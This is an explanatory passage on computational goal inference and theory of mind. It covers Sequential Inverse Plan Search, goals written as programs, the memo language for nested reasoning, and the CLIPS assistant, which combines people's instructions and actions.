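The advantage of modelling short-sighted plans is clearest in a maze called Doors, Keys & Gems. The agent wants one of three gems, some of which are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one example, the agent has a single key and uses it on the first of two doors in front of the blue gem, so it can never get through the second. SIPS infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a planner that looks only a little way ahead would head towards it.

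As a baseline, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a version of Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that uses value iteration. In this example, the baseline rates the red gem most probable throughout. Once the key has gone, the agent cannot reach any gem that could explain its behaviour, and the baseline's probabilities stop changing. The baseline also handles backtracking poorly, because the Boltzmann rule makes it fairly probable that an agent will undo its last few moves by chance. When an agent turns back for a second key, which it needs only for the blue gem, the baseline still rates the yellow gem most probable.

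In a pilot study, people watched ten such paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged the agent's goal every six steps. Their average judgements correlated much more strongly with SIPS (0.89) than with the baseline (0.51). However, the study was very small. The paper reports eight participants, while its supplement reports five.

The accuracy tests covered four domains. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger to one of three places. Block Words is the spelling task that Alanqary and colleagues later used. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker carries out one of 20 combinations of attacks on up to ten servers. The accuracy columns show how often the true goal was the most probable one after a quarter of the actions and after three quarters.

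| Domain | Goals | States | SIPS accuracy | Baseline accuracy | SIPS, seconds per step | Baseline, seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 0.53, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.92 | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.86 | 154 |
| Block Words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 0.78, 0.91 | 0.42, 0.56 | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 0.65, 0.87 | 0.05, 0.05 | 28.0 | 1,069 |

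The times include the start-up cost, spread over all the steps. The methods ran on different computers and were written in different programming languages, so the number of states each method visited is a fairer measure of effort. In Doors, Keys & Gems, SIPS visited about 2,100 states and the baseline visited 250,000.

Taxi is the exception because it has only 125 states, so value iteration converges within seconds. There the baseline ends up much more accurate than SIPS and takes about a sixteenth of the time per step. In Doors, Keys & Gems and Intrusion Detection, the baseline never does better than chance, because its values are still far from converging when it stops. The table therefore gives little evidence that a Boltzmann observer would be less accurate than SIPS if it could finish its computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a version of the baseline that was given the states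 the test paths would visit, information no real observer could have in advance. After three quarters of the actions, this version was more accurate than SIPS in all four domains.

An older plan-recognition method was usually even more accurate. At every step, it computes the best plan from the current state to each goal and adds the actions taken so far. It then penalises each goal according to how much longer this total is than the best plan from the start. It chose the right goal in nearly every problem by the three-quarter mark. But it took more than five minutes per step in Intrusion Detection, compared with about half a minute for SIPS, and it cannot account for actions that make the agent's own goal unreachable. Few of the test paths contained such failures, so these accuracy scores hardly reflect SIPS's main advantage.

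### When the assumed planner is wrong

In the accuracy tests, the inefficient paths came from the same agent model and settings that SIPS assumes, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested SIPS on agents that planned differently. The table gives its accuracy after three quarters of the actions. Guessing would score 0.33 in the maze and 0.20 in Block Words.

| Source of the actions | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
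|---|---|---|
| Agent that fits the assumptions | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Average budget of 8 states (q = 0.8) | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Average budget of 19 states (r = 1) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average budget of 76 states (r = 4) | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Noisier search (γ = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Different heuristic | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Boltzmann-rational agent | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Optimal agent | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five human players | 0.79 | 0.73 |

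Accuracy falls most when the agent's behaviour is close to random. This happens with the smallest budget in the maze and with the different heuristic in Block Words. The Block Words heuristic only counts how many parts of the goal remain to be done, which is a poor guide when blocks have to come off one pile before they can go onto another. SIPS identified only 43% of the goals of agents using it. Assuming the correct heuristic did not help (37%), so most of the loss comes from the behaviour, which carries little information about the goal. In the maze, the different heuristic takes account of walls and produces better plans. Accuracy for agents using it rises to 0.90 in the main results but falls slightly, from 0.83 to 0.80, in the supplement.

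The data from human players matter most for judging the method, because its inferences could be checked against the players' actual goals. In the maze and food-truck experiments described earlier, researchers could compare a model only with what observers believed. Here, each player received a goal and pressed keys to pursue it, 30 times in all. SIPS identified the goal in 79% of the mazes and 73% of the block puzzles. This is encouraging for a planner that was not fitted to people, but there were only five players, their goals came from short lists, and the paper reports no other method's accuracy on the same data.

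The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper. According to the published decision, the reviewers' main concerns were that SIPS assumes both that the observer knows the person's planning strategy and that actions always have predictable effects. The decision included a request that the paper explicitly acknowledge that the assumed planner could be wrong and that a realistic one would be hard to estimate. The robustness tests address part of this concern, since moderate errors in the settings do little damage, but most of the simulated agents in the tests are variations on the same design. A person who plans quite differently could still mislead the observer, and watching that person for longer would not necessarily correct the mistake.

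One reviewer at NeurIPS suggested that adding noise to the A* search might make it loop endlessly instead of producing human-like shortcuts. The same reviewer had read the code and questioned whether the project needed a probabilistic programming language, since its inference algorithm was largely written from scratch. That is a fair point about the labour involved, but the agent model, which sets out what the program assumes about people, is still short and separate from the inference code.

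### Goals that nobody listed in advance

SIPS chooses among goals that a programmer has listed, and using ten particles for each goal is practical only when the list is short. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) use Block Words to show how quickly the list can grow. A player with 9 to 11 lettered blocks can spell about 150 to 800 English words.

The program proposes goals based on what the person has done so far. Someone who boils a kettle may be making tea, and someone who has stacked blocks lettered I, N and K may be spelling "pink". To propose words, the program uses a character-level n-gram model, a table of how often each letter follows the few before it. It usually guesses a word that would complete the tower the player touched last. If that tower doesn't look like the beginning or end of a word, the program considers whether the player was trying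 to reach a block underneath.

Guessing in this way is fast, but it ignores what the player's actions cost. Suppose the player now puts a T on top of the P. The letters I, N and K still suggest "pink", yet a player who wanted to spell it would not have buried the P. Inverse planning is needed to lower the probability of "pink", and open-ended SIPS uses it to filter the guesses. At each step, it does the following:

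1. Propose N new words from the partial words on the table.
2. For each new word, work out how probable all the player's actions so far would be if that word were the goal.
3. Weight the word by its prior times that probability, divided by the probability of proposing it.
4. Update the words kept from earlier steps to take account of the latest action.
5. Redraw N particles from the combined set and merge duplicates.

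The division in step 3 corrects for words that come to mind easily. If the program proposes "pink" ten times as often as "stake", each appearance of "pink" should count for a tenth as much.

The agent model had also changed since 2020. At each planning step, the player now searches up to a fixed budget, estimates the cost of reaching the goal through each available action, and chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule. Planning is still limited, but the randomness is again in the choice of action rather than in the search.

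To test the method, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 people, each of whom watched 8 of 16 animations and typed in as many guesses as they liked. A correct word earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses. Some animations were straightforward, while others made an obvious guess irrational, as in the "pink" example. Others began with a misleading partial word or ended in an uncommon one. The researchers excluded 175 of the 800 sets of responses because participants never updated their guesses or only added to them.

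Similarity is the overlap between two distributions of guesses divided by their combined extent, so 1 means the distributions are identical and 0 means they don't overlap. The first row of the table compares one half of the participants with the other half.

| Source of the guesses | Similarity to people | Similarity when an obvious guess is irrational | Average probability of the true word | Seconds per action |
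|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.14 | – |
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 particles | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Exact inference over all the words | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.31 |
| Guessing without inverse planning, 2 particles | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.0004 |

The combined method matched people most closely, especially where an obvious guess was irrational. It also had some of the same limitations. When the player was spelling "mother" but began with what looked like "atom" or "custom", both people and the two-particle version kept favoring those words for too long. Few people thought of "chump" until the last step, whereas exact inference gave it a noticeable probability earlier because it includes every word from the start.

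These results are less decisive than the ordering suggests, because the differences in similarity are modest and the researchers chose the settings to match the same participants used in the comparison. The prior mattered more than the method of inference. When open-ended SIPS used unadjusted everyday word frequencies, its similarity to people fell from 0.35 to 0.21, and a flatter distribution restored it. People playing a word game apparently expect rarer words than they would in ordinary text.

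For an assistive system, inferring the correct goal matters more than reasoning like a person. With ten or more particles, open-ended SIPS gave the true word an average probability of about 0.18, compared with 0.15 for exact inference. An approximation can be more accurate because exact inference is exact only relative to the prior and planner it assumes, and both were imperfect. With two particles, the probability of the true word had a standard deviation of 0.22 across runs, so two runs on the same actions could give very different answers. With 50 particles, the standard deviation fell to 0.05, and processing each action took just under a second.

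### Goals written as programs

Even a large dictionary is a finite list, and a word is a simple kind of goal. People also set themselves goals with conditions, sequences and scores. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, mention a man who decided to park in every space of a supermarket car park. To represent such goals, they write each one as a program that takes a record of someone's behaviour and returns a score. A simple throwing game looks roughly like this:

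```
ball_in_bin happens when:
    the player holds a ball
    then the ball is in the air and out of the player's hands
    then the ball comes to rest in the bin
score: 1 point for each time ball_in_bin happens
```

Davidson and colleagues showed people a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a one-player game. They translated 98 of these games by hand into a language they had adapted from PDDL. The resulting programs used 126 different structures, such as "the player once holds an object". The five most common made up almost half of all uses, and 63 appeared only once. A language that combines a few common parts with many rare ones can therefore express a wide range of goals without a separate entry for each.

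Generating new games requires a measure of how much a candidate resembles a human game. Davidson and colleagues describe each game by 89 features, such as the size of the program, whether it contains redundant conditions, and whether people playing in the room had ever done what the game requires. This measure, called fitness, is a weighted sum of the features. To learn the weights, they made damaged copies of the human games by replacing random parts of the code, then adjusted the weights until the originals scored higher than the copies.

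An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites then searches for games with high fitness. It sorts games into cells by broad characteristics, such as the kinds of play they involve, and repeatedly changes a random game from its collection. The new version enters the collection if its cell is empty or it is fitter than the game already there. Keeping only one game per cell prevents the collection from filling with near-copies of one good game. Half of the 2,000 games in the final collection had higher fitness than the median human game.

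A hundred new participants rated human and generated games on five-point scales without knowing which were which. Generated games from cells that also contained a human game received similar ratings to the human games, with no significant difference on any of seven measures. Generated games from cells without a human game scored about 1.4 points lower than human games for human-likeness and about a point lower for being understandable and fun to play. Some of them combined sensible parts incoherently, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks for no common purpose.

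The first result leaves open whether people can tell the difference. The estimated gap in human-likeness was 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.27, so the data are compatible with a real gap of about 0.7 points. Raters also agreed poorly with one another. The lower ratings elsewhere are clearer evidence, and suggest that the method is reliable mainly near the examples it learned from.

Davidson and colleagues propose, as a long-term project, that an observer could use such a model as a prior over goals. The fitness function ranks programs but does not give their probabilities, so this would require choosing a way to convert fitness into probability. Some goals are also hard to write as programs, such as wanting to do well in school, because people disagree about what counts as success and may not have decided for themselves.

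*Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up that tests a small part of the proposal. Participants invented games in which they launched a ball at bins, conveyor belts and portals. They created 394 goals and were asked to attempt each of their own at least six times. For 354 of these goals, a program simulated every possible shot (100 levels of power and 360 angles), scored each shot under the goal, and converted the scores into probabilities with a softened Boltzmann rule. Given one person's shots, it then chose the goal that made them most probable.

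With between two and eight candidate goals, the program did substantially better than chance, though Davidson and colleagues describe it as far from perfect. It has no prior, and it assumes that each shot is an attempt to score well, so an inventor who deliberately demonstrated a bad shot would mislead it. The program also chose among goals that people had already written down, so it doesn't show how an observer would find the right goal program among the infinitely many possible ones.

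### Where the computing time goes

These methods pay for inference in different ways. The table shows which quantities increase the work, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Before the first action | At each action |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration for each goal | Goals × states × rounds of updating | Almost nothing |
| Best plan for each goal | One complete plan per goal | Another complete plan per goal |
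| SIPS with a list of goals | One short search per particle | A short search for each particle whose plan has run out |
| Open-ended SIPS | Nothing | Particles × search budget, plus earlier actions for new goals |

Every method that works from a list of possible goals takes longer as the list grows. If G is the number of goals, B the search budget and T the number of actions, exact inference with the later version of SIPS takes time proportional to G × B × T. With 800 words, a budget of 100 and ten actions, that is 800,000 units of search. Open-ended SIPS replaces G with the number of particles. With two particles, it was about 90 times faster than exact inference in the Block Words study. But it must test each new word against everything the player has done so far, so in the worst case its total time grows with the square of T. In practice, reusing earlier results keeps the growth closer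 to proportional to T.

SIPS can be used in large state spaces because it does not have to visit every state. In Intrusion Detection, it visited about 13,000 of the 10³⁰ states. But the quality of its searches depends on the heuristic that guides them, and someone has to supply one that suits the task. Long plans are also difficult because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four choices at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion sequences. A fixed search budget keeps the amount of computation from growing that fast, but it meant losing some accuracy in the Block Words study, where larger budgets generally improved accuracy.

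SIPS has become much faster since the first experiments, in which each additional step took between 0.7 and 6.6 seconds. *Research Statement*, by Xuan, the lead author of the work on SIPS, reports a speed of 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor, and 13.3 milliseconds per step in a maze with gems. Zhi-Xuan's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025), describes inference as faster than real time, with hundreds of possible goals. These speeds are for worlds made of discrete facts and squares, where a planner can check the effect of an action with very little computation.

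To judge whether a robot arm's demonstration fits a goal, an observer has to consider how the arm could have gripped and moved each object, in both the observed plan and the alternatives the demonstrator passed up. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) makes this tractable by running large batches of these calculations in parallel on graphics processors. It also stores the results and reuses them when two candidate goals lead to the same planning problem, even if their code differs.

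## Programs in which minds reason about other minds

In the examples so far, people have dealt with mazes, food trucks and lettered blocks. But much of what people do depends on what they expect other people to do. Suppose Ana's colleague Ben wants to have lunch with her but doesn't know where she is going. To predict where Ben will walk, an observer needs a model of Ben that includes Ben's model of Ana. Running one inference inside another is called nested inference.

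### One mind inside another

Ben doesn't know Ana's tastes, so he gives noodles and salad a probability of 0.5 each. But he knows how she weighs lunch against walking, and works out that she will be at the noodle bar with probability 0.625 and at the café with probability 0.375. Meeting her is worth 10 to him and he doesn't mind the walk, so the bar is worth 6.25 to him and the café 3.75. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, he goes to the bar with probability 0.92, and his chance of meeting her is 0.61.

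Now suppose the onlooker sees Ben walk to the café. Ben would do this 8% of the time if he wanted to meet Ana, and 92% of the time if avoiding her were worth 10 to him. An onlooker who thought the two motives equally likely beforehand now gives a probability of 0.92 that he is avoiding her. To calculate this, the onlooker had to work out what Ben expected Ana to do, so the onlooker's program contains Ben's, which contains Ana's.

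Each level multiplies the number of cases. Ana has two possible tastes and two places to go, which makes four cases. Ben compares each of his two options with those four, which makes eight, and the onlooker considers two motives for Ben, which makes sixteen. If every mind had ten possible private states and ten possible actions, one mind would have 100 cases, two would have 10,000 and three would have a million. Storing results saves work when the inner calculation is the same in every outer case, as Ana's is here. It saves less when the private states are beliefs about the next mind. An onlooker who thinks Ben might hold any of ten beliefs about Ana has to work out Ana's choice ten times.

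The chain of reasoning also has to stop somewhere, since Ana might be wondering where Ben will go. People seem to stop early. The COSMOS Summer School's *memo tutorial sidebar* describes a game in which players choose a number from 0 to 100, trying to guess two-thirds of the average guess. A player who expects the others to guess at random should guess 33, and one who expects everyone else to reason that way should guess 22. The average guess was 24.8, and the winner guessed 17.

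### Ben's lunch in memo

According to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*, the programming language memo began with a conference lunch in June 2024. Researchers there complained that models of minds reasoning about other minds could take weeks to write and sometimes days to run. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced memo to address both problems. It is a domain-specific language, meaning it handles one kind of task and leaves the rest to general-purpose languages such as Python.

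In slightly simplified memo, Ben's lunch looks like this:

```
ben: thinks[
    ana: chooses(taste in Tastes, wpp=1),
    ana: chooses(place in Places, wpp=exp(value(taste, place)))
]
ben: wants(meeting = (place == ana.place))
ben: chooses(place in Places, wpp=exp(10 * EU[meeting]))
return E[ ben[ Pr[place == ana.place] ] ]
```

The `thinks` block holds Ben's model of Ana. `wpp` stands for "with probability proportional to", and the model makes Ana's two possible tastes equally likely and has her choose a place by the Boltzmann rule. The function `value` is ordinary Python and returns the worth of each lunch minus the walk. The `wants` line states Ben's goal before he has chosen a place, and memo looks ahead in the program to find the choices that affect it. `EU` is expected utility, an average over everything Ben is unsure of. The last line returns the probability Ben assigns to a meeting,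 which is 0.61.

Within Ben's statements, `ana.place` refers to where Ben thinks Ana might be. Her actual choice would need a separate line outside the brackets. Because memo keeps Ben's belief separate from Ana's choice, he can act on a false belief. If he finds Ana at the café, an `observes` statement updates his model of her, and his probability that she prefers salad rises from 0.5 to 0.976.

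### Programs that memo rejects

A modeller could easily leave out the average and write Ben's choice as `wpp=exp(10 if place == ana.place else 0)`, which would make Ben favour the place where Ana is. Ben doesn't know where she is, so memo reports an error and doesn't run the program. *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum, 2025) gives a simplified version of the rule behind this check: an agent may choose according to an expression only if the agent knows the expression's value. Ben doesn't know the value of `ana.place`, but he knows his own expectations about it, so he can choose by the average.

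WebPPL would run the equivalent program. It would draw a place for Ana and a place for Ben, then favour the runs in which the two match. It would put the probability of a meeting above 0.9999, although Ben could raise it to at most 0.63 by always going to the bar. It would also give Ben a 0.63 probability of choosing the bar, when the correct figure is 0.92. In a similar example from Chandra and colleagues, one person wants to avoid another, and the faulty program gives them no chance of meeting, as if the first person could control where the second went. These errors arise because WebPPL doesn't record whose choice each random variable represents. Experienced programmers make these mistakes fairly often.

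*Reasoning about "Reasoning about Reasoning"* (Zhang and Amin, 2022) had already given nested queries a formal semantics, which provides a basis for proving two such programs equivalent. memo's check is automatic but narrower. It covers only what each agent can know and control, so an auditor would still have to look separately for wrong costs and missing motives.

### Arrays, gradients and speed

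memo computes its answers exactly, by working through every case. To do so quickly, it translates a model into operations on arrays, which are tables of numbers with one axis for each choice. For Ana, it starts from a two-by-two table of the value of each place under each taste. It takes the exponential of all four numbers, divides each row by its total and averages the two rows, which gives Ben's 0.625 and 0.375. A larger model uses the same operations on bigger arrays, and a graphics processor (GPU) can work on many cells at once.

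A program that simulates runs would only approximate these numbers. In *Generative Models 1*, a tutorial that uses memo, 1,000 simulated tosses of a pair of coins produce two heads 23.4% of the time, while direct calculation gives exactly 25%.

The array calculations are also differentiable, so memo can compute how a small change in any parameter would change the predictions, which helps researchers fit a model to people's judgements. Suppose that people who see Ana walk to the café give a probability of 0.90 that she prefers salad, while the model gives 0.976 at β = 1. The gradient shows that lowering β would reduce the mismatch, and roughly by how much. Using the gradient to adjust β a few times leads to β = 0.64. With one parameter, a researcher could instead try a range of values. With five parameters and ten values for each, that would take 100,000 runs of the model, whereas gradient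 descent adjusts all five at every step.

How much time and code memo saves depends on what it is compared with. *Building computational models of social cognition in memo* (Chandra, Houlihan and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports that memo models typically run 100 to 1,000 times as fast as previous approaches, often with a fourth or a fifth as much code as handwritten versions. MIT reports speed-ups of 3,000 times or more in some cases and code up to three times shorter. According to memo's page on PyPI, where programmers download the language, a POMDP solver takes 15 lines in memo and runs as fast as a hand-optimised one of 200 lines. An expert can therefore match memo's speed with enough effort, and the largest speed-ups probably come from comparisons with slower general-purpose tools. Those tools may still be the realistic alternative for a researcher who isn't an expert in GPU programming.

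### A theory of mind as a small language

memo's designers have since proposed that a language of this kind could describe how people think. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, start from a gap in earlier work. Baker and colleagues' food-truck program mixes assumptions about minds, such as Bayesian updating, with facts about parking spots and walls. It models one situation, and a chess game would need a different program. On the new proposal, a person's theory of mind is the language in which they could write both. memo's compiler contains noisily rational choice and Bayesian updating but nothing about trucks or chess, which the programmer supplies.

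One example combines memo with a physics simulator that a different team wrote. An agent jumps on its way to a target, and a screen hides whatever is beneath the jump. The simulator calculates where each push would send the agent's body, and the memo program assumes that the agent prefers to reach the target with little effort. Since jumping takes more effort than walking, the program infers, as adults do, that there is probably a wall behind the screen.

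If theories of mind are languages, then changing the language should give a different theory. Chandra and colleagues remove `thinks` and `observes` from memo but keep `knows`, which gives an agent direct access to a fact. They call the result memo-junior and apply it to a classic experiment in which a child discovers that a box for sweets contains a pencil, then predicts what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. Adults say sweets, but three-year-olds usually say a pencil. A `thinks` block in full memo can give the friend a false belief, but in memo-junior the programmer can only connect the friend to the box with `knows`, which refers to the box's real contents, so the program predicts a pencil.

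Young children can understand that other people have desires different from their own. In another experiment, children who liked crackers nevertheless gave broccoli to an adult who had shown disgust at the crackers and pleasure at the broccoli. memo-junior can represent this as well, because `wants` doesn't require a nested model of the world. This may explain why children understand desires before beliefs.

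The match with the sweet-box experiment is partly built in, because Chandra and colleagues removed the construct that represents false beliefs. They stipulate that three-year-olds fail the task because they cannot represent such beliefs, while acknowledging that much about this stage of development is disputed. They also report that `knows` appears 87 times in 24 published memo models and `thinks` 43 times, which they say fits the view that knowledge is a more basic concept than belief. But the count reflects what modellers find convenient, so it is weak evidence about children.

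Chandra and colleagues concede that memo is not a perfect model of an adult's theory of mind and may not be the best available one. They leave open whether such a language should include pain, personality and social groups. They do not yet have a concrete way to define the space of all possible theories of mind. Their account of how a child might come to add `thinks`, by comparing how well languages predict behaviour and how complex they are, is also only a suggestion.

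### Where listing every case stops working

Exact enumeration needs a finite list of cases and enough memory to hold them. With ten private states and ten actions per mind, a chain of five minds has ten billion cases, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. A sixth mind would raise this to four terabytes. Planning further ahead can multiply the cases again, as it does for a single agent. Solving the interactive POMDP, the general model for agents who act under uncertainty about one another's beliefs, is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. memo can express such models, but a faster processor doesn't change how the work grows.

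A program cannot list every position and route in continuous space unless the programmer first divides the space into a grid. Several years before memo, Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate (2018), in *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs*, used sampling to model nested reasoning in continuous space. A chaser searches a map of Bremen, Germany, for a runner whose starting point, destination and route are unknown. The runner knows where the chaser is but not where the chaser will go next. The chaser has a 45-degree field of view, which buildings can block.

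The program nests three models. The innermost is a naive chaser who heads for a random destination. The middle one is a runner who imagines this naive chaser and favours routes that stay out of its sight. The outermost is a chaser who imagines such runners and favours routes that keep them in view. At each step, the program samples K routes for the chaser and L imagined runners for each route, then makes one move and plans again.

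Seaman and colleagues ran 50 trials for each pairing of a simpler or more sophisticated chaser with a simpler or more sophisticated runner. The table shows how often the chaser detected the runner.

| Chaser | Runner ignores the chaser | Runner tries to avoid a naive chaser |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the runner ignores it | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Assumes the runner tries to avoid it | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Modelling the chaser helped the runner greatly, cutting detections from 49 to 18. The more sophisticated chaser detected this runner 28 times, but ten more detections in 50 trials is only borderline evidence of an improvement. The chaser did no worse when it overestimated a simple runner. These results do not show how well the chaser would do against a person, because every agent was simulated and the runner that tried to avoid detection was exactly the kind that the more sophisticated chaser assumed.

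### Sampling inside sampling

Nested sampling has another problem, which is that noise in the inner estimate biases the outer one. Suppose Ben imagines Ana's lunch just once instead of averaging over everything she might do. He will nearly always go wherever he imagined her going, so he ends up at the bar 63% of the time instead of 92%. With ten imagined lunches per decision, the figure is about 76%, and with a hundred it is about 90%. Repeating Ben's decision many times doesn't remove the bias. An onlooker who simulates a hundred Bens, each imagining a hundred Anas, already needs 10,000 samples.

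Seaman and colleagues avoid this bias by using a different choice rule. Their chaser weights a route by the average of exp(reward) over the imagined runners, whereas an expected-utility planner would use exp(average reward). Sampling is valid under their rule for any number of imagined runners, but the rule makes the chaser favor long shots. Under it, Ben would go to the bar only 63% of the time no matter how many Anas he imagined, just as in the faulty WebPPL program.

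The method still required a lot of computation. To find out how best to divide the samples between the two levels, Seaman and colleagues fixed K × L at 2,048, or about 57,000 imagined runner paths in a 28-step episode. The whole experiment took just over four million calls to the path planner. Estimates generally became steadier with more imagined runners and fewer chaser routes, but they got worse when there were very few chaser routes.

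Newer systems make sampling on this scale much faster. GenJAX, which Becker, Huot and colleagues (2026) present in *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference*, brings Gen's approach to GPUs. A programmer writes the code for one sample, and an operation called `vmap` turns it into code that processes many samples in parallel. In a curve-fitting example, the running time stays nearly constant as the number of samples grows, until the GPU runs out of memory. GenJAX runs nearly as fast as handwritten array code and can outperform several established systems, including Gen.

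One of its case studies uses sampling on a problem far too large for enumeration. In the Game of Life, a simple rule turns each pattern of filled and empty squares into the next. Becker and colleagues use the program to infer, from a board of 512 by 512 squares, an earlier board that could have produced it. There are 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ possible boards, but the program finds good approximate answers in milliseconds on a consumer GPU.

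To get such results, the programmer often has to design the inference as well as the model. Like Gen, GenJAX lets users write their own methods for proposing and revising hypotheses, as the designers of Sequential Inverse Plan Search did. Becker and colleagues used another curve-fitting example, in which some data points were outliers, to show why a model may need a custom algorithm. A basic sampling method picked out the likely outliers but left the curve very uncertain. Neither the curve-fitting examples nor the Game of Life study involves one mind reasoning about another, so they don't show how many samples a nested model of people would need.

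## Using instructions and statements as evidence

People who want help often ask for it, and their words are evidence about their goals. Requests tend to be incomplete because speakers expect the listener to fill in the rest from the situation. Modelling this fully would take more nested inference, because Ana chooses her words by predicting how Ben will interpret them, and Ben interprets them by working out what she predicted.

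Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid most of this nesting in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) by treating speaker and listener as one mind. A person and a robot share a goal and a single plan that covers them both, and the person puts part of the plan into words. Taken literally, this is odd, since two halves of one mind would have nothing to tell each other. The researchers defend it as an approximation that spares an observer from modelling each partner's beliefs about the other. The observer then needs only one more likelihood than before:

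P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | plan) × P(actions | plan)

In one maze, a person can walk straight to a green gem, but the red, yellow and blue gems are behind locked doors. The person asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" After this request, the green gem is unlikely to be the goal, because the person could reach it without help. The red gem is also unlikely, because it is closer to a different door. The movements of the person and the helper then provide evidence about whether the goal is the yellow gem or the blue one.

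In the experiment, 120 people watched such animations, half with the instructions and half without. The correlation between the model's judgements and theirs was 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. In the blue-door maze, people who saw only the actions did not catch up with those who had read the request until the robot opened the door, about three quarters of the way through.

### From a plan to a request

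That program was an onlooker. Cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), which Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, gives a similar model to the assistant itself. In pseudocode, its model of the person looks like this:

```
goal = pick one of the possible goals
plan = joint_plan(goal), covering the person and the assistant
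at each time step:
    the person acts by the Boltzmann rule, following the plan
    if the person decides to speak:
        actions = the important actions coming up in the plan
        command = a random selection of a few of these
        words   = language_model(command, examples)
```

A command is a formal note such as "you unlock door 1, where door 1 is blue". The language model receives the command, along with 12 or 18 examples of commands turned into English, and returns the probability of the exact words the person used. Several commands could have produced the same words, so CLIPS adds them up:

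P(words | plan) = Σ P(words | command) × P(command | plan)

The language model does not plan or choose how to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used base models, meaning models trained only to predict text, because training a model to follow instructions can make its probabilities overconfident.

CLIPS also leaves the assistant's own actions out of the evidence. Otherwise, a robot that had not moved yet would treat its idleness as part of the joint plan and infer that the person's goal required no help.

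### Which bowl does Ana want?

Suppose Ana is making lunch at home with a robot's help. She takes a carrot from the fridge and says, "Can you get me a bowl?" There are several bowls in the kitchen. With invented likelihoods, the robot's calculation is as follows:

| Ana is making | Prior | Probability of taking a carrot | Probability of the request | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noodle soup | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
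| salad | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| a sandwich | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The carrot alone would give salad a probability of 0.60 and leave a sandwich at 0.20. The request alone would nearly rule out a sandwich but leave soup and salad equally likely.

The robot still has to choose a bowl. CLIPS computes the cost of each possible action under each goal, averages these costs across goals using their posterior probabilities as weights, and takes the action with the lowest average. If we leave out the sandwich, the probabilities are 0.25 for soup and 0.75 for salad. In this example, the cost is the number of steps until Ana has a bowl she can use, including a second trip if the first bowl is wrong.

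| The robot fetches | Cost if soup | Cost if salad | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| the soup bowl | 4 | 16 | 13 |
| the salad bowl | 16 | 4 | 7 |
| a mixing bowl that would do for either | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mixing bowl is the best choice overall, although it is not the best for either meal. The salad bowl would be the better choice if the probability of salad rose above 0.83. CLIPS made a similar choice in a maze with two red doors. When the person asked it to unlock a red door, it chose the one that led to both the blue and the green gem.

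### How much the combination helps

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems with four possible goals each, and on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household, with 6 to 12 goals. A hundred people also judged the maze problems. The table gives the maze results from the corrected version of *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. The literal assistant carries out the request with the least effort, without considering the goal. GPT-4V is an OpenAI model that accepts images.

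| Source | Probability of the true goal | Share of the best helping actions chosen | Plan length relative to CLIPS | Correlation with people's goal judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.85 | – | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Literal assistant | – | 0.54 | 1.55 | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.37 | – | 0.10 |

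In one problem, the person asked for a single red key but needed two, and CLIPS fetched both. In a household problem, the person put three plates on the table and asked for "the forks and knives", so the assistant had to infer that the person needed three of each. Across the household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

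The fairest comparison is with versions of CLIPS that lack one kind of evidence, and it shows a clear benefit from combining words and actions. The comparison with GPT-4V is weaker because GPT-4V received only the last frame of each animation, while people saw all of it, and much stronger models have since replaced it. The tests also used a simulated person as the one receiving help, who planned jointly with the robot much as CLIPS assumes.

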